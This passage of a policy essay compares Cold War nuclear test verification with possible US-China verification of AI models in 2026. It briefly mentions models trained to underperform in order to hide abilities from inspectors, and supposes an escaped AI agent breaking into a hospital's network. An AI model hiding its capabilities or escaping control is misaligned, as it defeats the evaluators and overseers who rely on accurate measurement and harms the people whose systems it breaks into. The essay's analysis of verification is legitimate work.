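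The Reagan administration thought this was too uncertain and wanted to use CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole near the bomb, and when the bomb explodes they measure how fast the shock wave travels along the cable. *Monitoring yields of underground nuclear tests using hydrodynamic methods* explains that the wave starts out faster when the yield is greater. It also calls CORRTEX more intrusive than seismic methods, because the foreign team has to work at the test site.

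The two sides settled the argument by trying both methods on the same explosions. The agreement authorised one test in each country, with yields between 100 and 150 kilotons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*. Teams from each country visited the other's test site in January 1988 to prepare. The Nevada explosion, called Kearsarge, followed on 17 August, and the Soviet one at Semipalatinsk in September. The United States hoped to give the Soviet Union the information it needed to accept routine use of CORRTEX, according to a White House statement (Reagan Library, 1988).

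The method protected the most important secrets because the cable measured the shock wave in the surrounding rock, so the visitors did not need to look inside the bomb's canister. The Americans also kept the demonstration separate from their weapons research. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* quotes an official as saying that the Kearsarge test's only purpose was to demonstrate the monitoring equipment.

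The hosts still took a risk. Discover's *Testing nuclear weapons is more important than ever* describes Siegfried Hecker, director of the Los Alamos laboratory, waiting in the control room with seven Soviet scientists and worrying that the bomb would fizzle. An accurate measurement of a failed bomb would have revealed a weakness in the American deterrent.

The experiments gave both governments enough confidence in the methods to agree on detailed rules, and the treaty came into force on 11 December 1990. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017) says the treaty was the first in which the two countries agreed to share data about their nuclear testing.

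The new rules let either side measure any test the other planned above 50 kilotons, using seismic stations, cables or both, and inspect the site before tests above 35 kilotons. If one side carried out too few large tests, the other could use cables on some of the smaller ones to improve its own distant measurements. A state might also try to cheat by exploding a bomb in a large cavity, which can muffle the shaking. A state planning a test above 35 kilotons in a cavity larger than 20,000 cubic metres therefore first had to agree with its rival on how to verify it.

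The technique for measuring nuclear tests was available long before the American and Soviet governments were ready to use it together. American scientists first used the technique, CORRTEX, in a nuclear test in 1976. The joint experiment came 12 years later, after Mikhail Gorbachev had taken power and relations had improved, so good measurement alone did not create the trust. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* quotes participants who thought the personal contacts mattered more than the equipment, and Los Alamos National Laboratory traces its later cooperation with Russian nuclear laboratories to those contacts.

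### Sharing missile flight data

The superpowers also agreed to share evidence about how well their missiles performed. During a test flight, a missile radios measurements such as acceleration to its engineers. Foreign ships and ground stations can record the signals, but encrypted signals reveal little. The SALT II agreement of 1979 banned encryption only where it would impede verification. This left the two sides to argue over which signals the other side needed, and the United States later accused the Soviet Union of breaking the rule.

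The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, required each side, with limited exceptions, to broadcast all data from its missile flights without encryption. After a flight, each side also had to give the other recordings of the data and the information needed to interpret them.

Each side used the data to estimate how much weight the other's missiles could deliver, which START limited. Mass equals force divided by acceleration, so if an upper stage's engine pushes with 300,000 newtons and an instrument on board records an acceleration of 20 metres per second squared, the total mass is 15,000 kilograms. If the stage and its remaining fuel account for 12,000 kilograms of that, the missile is carrying 3,000. The data could also show how many times a missile carried out the procedure for releasing a warhead.

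These measurements revealed much more than a count of missiles would have, but not how to manufacture the engines. The exceptions let each side keep some data secret. The next treaty, New START, protected more data by requiring exchanges on no more than five flights per side each year and letting the country that launched the missiles choose which flights. New START didn't limit the weight a missile could carry, so the exchange served mainly to build confidence.

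This openness depended on relations between the two governments. Russia suspended its part in New START's transparency measures in 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts. An AI agreement that relied on regular access to models could lose its evidence in the same way, just when suspicion was highest. Records already handed over, such as hashes of model weights, would still have some value.

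### Why models are harder to measure than bombs

To find out whether a 200-kiloton bomb works, a state has to set off a forbidden explosion, which instruments in other countries will record. An AI developer can find out in private that its model exceeds a limit, then give inspectors a weaker version or train the model to underperform. Hiding a model's ability may take only a little extra training, whereas muffling a large explosion takes an enormous cavity.

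An AI model survives its evaluation, so inspectors might steal a copy, and its owner can retrain it the next day. Neither problem arose with the Kearsarge nuclear test, because the explosion destroyed the bomb and the Soviet visitors could take home only measurements.

The superpowers had a unit they both understood, the kiloton. AI testers have no equivalent. A missile's acceleration has one correct value, even if instruments may measure it badly, but a model's score depends on how the testers run the test.

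Nuclear inspectors started with much more information than AI inspectors would. Seismic stations could already detect large explosions, so visits to test sites mainly improved estimates of the explosions' size. An inspecting state has no comparable way to detect a secret AI model from a distance. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, detection would depend much more on on-site access for AI than it did for nuclear tests, so that access would have to reveal more about the inspected state.

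The 1988 experiment is therefore a better guide to how rivals might agree on a measurement than to how they might find hidden models. It also suggests that the first measurement should not involve anyone's most advanced work, since the Kearsarge test was only a demonstration.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI risks, but their public agreements do not include inspection. After President Trump and President Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to set up a channel to communicate about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese government's announcement,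 which made the same commitments but used the term AI.

Trump did not want the talks to change much. Before the summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and claimed that China did too, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, says he has made clear that he does not want to share America's technological lead with China. He was also reluctant to add safeguards that might weaken that lead.

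Xi put more emphasis on human control of AI. He said in Washington that both countries had a responsibility to maintain it, and he repeated the point in November. But China could support stricter safety measures and still refuse to let Americans examine its models, just as the Soviet Union supported disarmament for decades while resisting inspections.

Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that the incident channel would first require each government to have a domestic system for making AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other. He suggested that they might report an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. He also warned that whether the channel survived tense periods would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

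An incident report can reveal what a model can do. If Washington warned Beijing that an escaped AI agent had broken into a hospital's network, Chinese officials would learn that an American developer had an agent capable of doing so, perhaps months before the company released the model. A government could reveal less by describing the danger without the method, but a warning with too little detail would not help the hospital's engineers.

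On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further than the September announcement. In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, he said that Washington expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release. He did not offer to exchange the results or to let Chinese officials test American models. He added that neither country should have illusions about their differences.

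The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that China called for closer coordination on AI safety after the meeting. The White House had said in September that the two sides had agreed to establish the incident channel, but the article says they had agreed "in principle to explore" it and that its scope and operation were still unclear. Three days before the meeting, Washington had announced new restrictions to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in overseas data centres, and Beijing had threatened to retaliate. The leaders planned to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

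The clearest new commitment in Shenzhen concerned weapons. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations (Rediff, 2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

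Rival states would find it hard to accept inspection. Inspectors would need to see how orders pass through a rival's armed forces, which both sides guard even more closely than AI companies guard their code. A state's promise about how it handles those orders may still influence its own officers and engineers, but a rival would mostly have to take it on trust.

### Exchanging methods, exchanging results and allowing inspection

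Bessent's proposal could become a useful form of verification or remain a discussion among experts, depending largely on what the two governments exchange.

| Arrangement | What each state provides | How it could mislead its rival |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of test methods | Descriptions of tests, perhaps with sample questions | Keep its best methods to itself |
| Exchange of results | Scores for named models | Report false scores, or leave out its strongest models |
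| Inspection | Supervised access to models, records or sites | Present a weaker model or hide a site |

If the United States explained how it tests whether models can help make biological weapons, China could run the same tests on its own models without telling anyone the results. Both countries might become safer, but neither would know more about what the other had built. Sharing test methods is the easiest arrangement to accept because it gives away few commercial secrets. The two countries could share general methods and a few sample questions but keep the actual inspection questions secret, which would make it harder to prepare a model for the other side's tests.

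A rival state would learn more from test results than from a register entry, but only if it believed them. It could check either one if the developer published the model's weights. A score for a secret model would mean little to the rival unless the state reporting it also allowed an inspection.

The 1988 experiment suggests that rival states could work towards inspection by first comparing their testing methods. American and Chinese testers could start with an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2. Each team would test the same file with its own methods, and the two would then compare scores and work out why they differed. Neither country would reveal a secret model, and the exercise might bring them closer to a shared unit for measuring capabilities.

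In a second round, each government could let the other test an older private model under guard. The host would choose a model whose loss would do little harm, much as the Americans used a bomb that served only to demonstrate the monitors. The teams could also check whether an enclave or a guarded machine protected both the weights and the test questions. The governments would not need to decide whether to admit inspectors to their strongest models until after this round.

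Rival states would probably stop short of accepting inspection at present. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the limited agreements of September may already be close to the most that the US-China relationship can support. China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, so each side has a strong reason to keep working in secret.

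Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* objects more generally to starting with verification, arguing that adversaries must first be willing in principle to make a deal and do not seem willing today. The 12 years between the first use of CORRTEX and the joint experiment support this view. However, Vaynman's later research suggests that this willingness can change quickly. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, her 2026 book finds that uncertainty caused by domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible.

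Gorbachev's rise created such an opportunity, and the Americans already had a measuring technique they could offer to demonstrate. AI inspectors do not yet have an equivalent. Researchers have tested enclaves only with cooperative companies, and nobody can reliably prove that a model isn't hiding an ability. Joint tests on open-weight models would let the two countries work on some of these problems before either was ready to accept an inspection.
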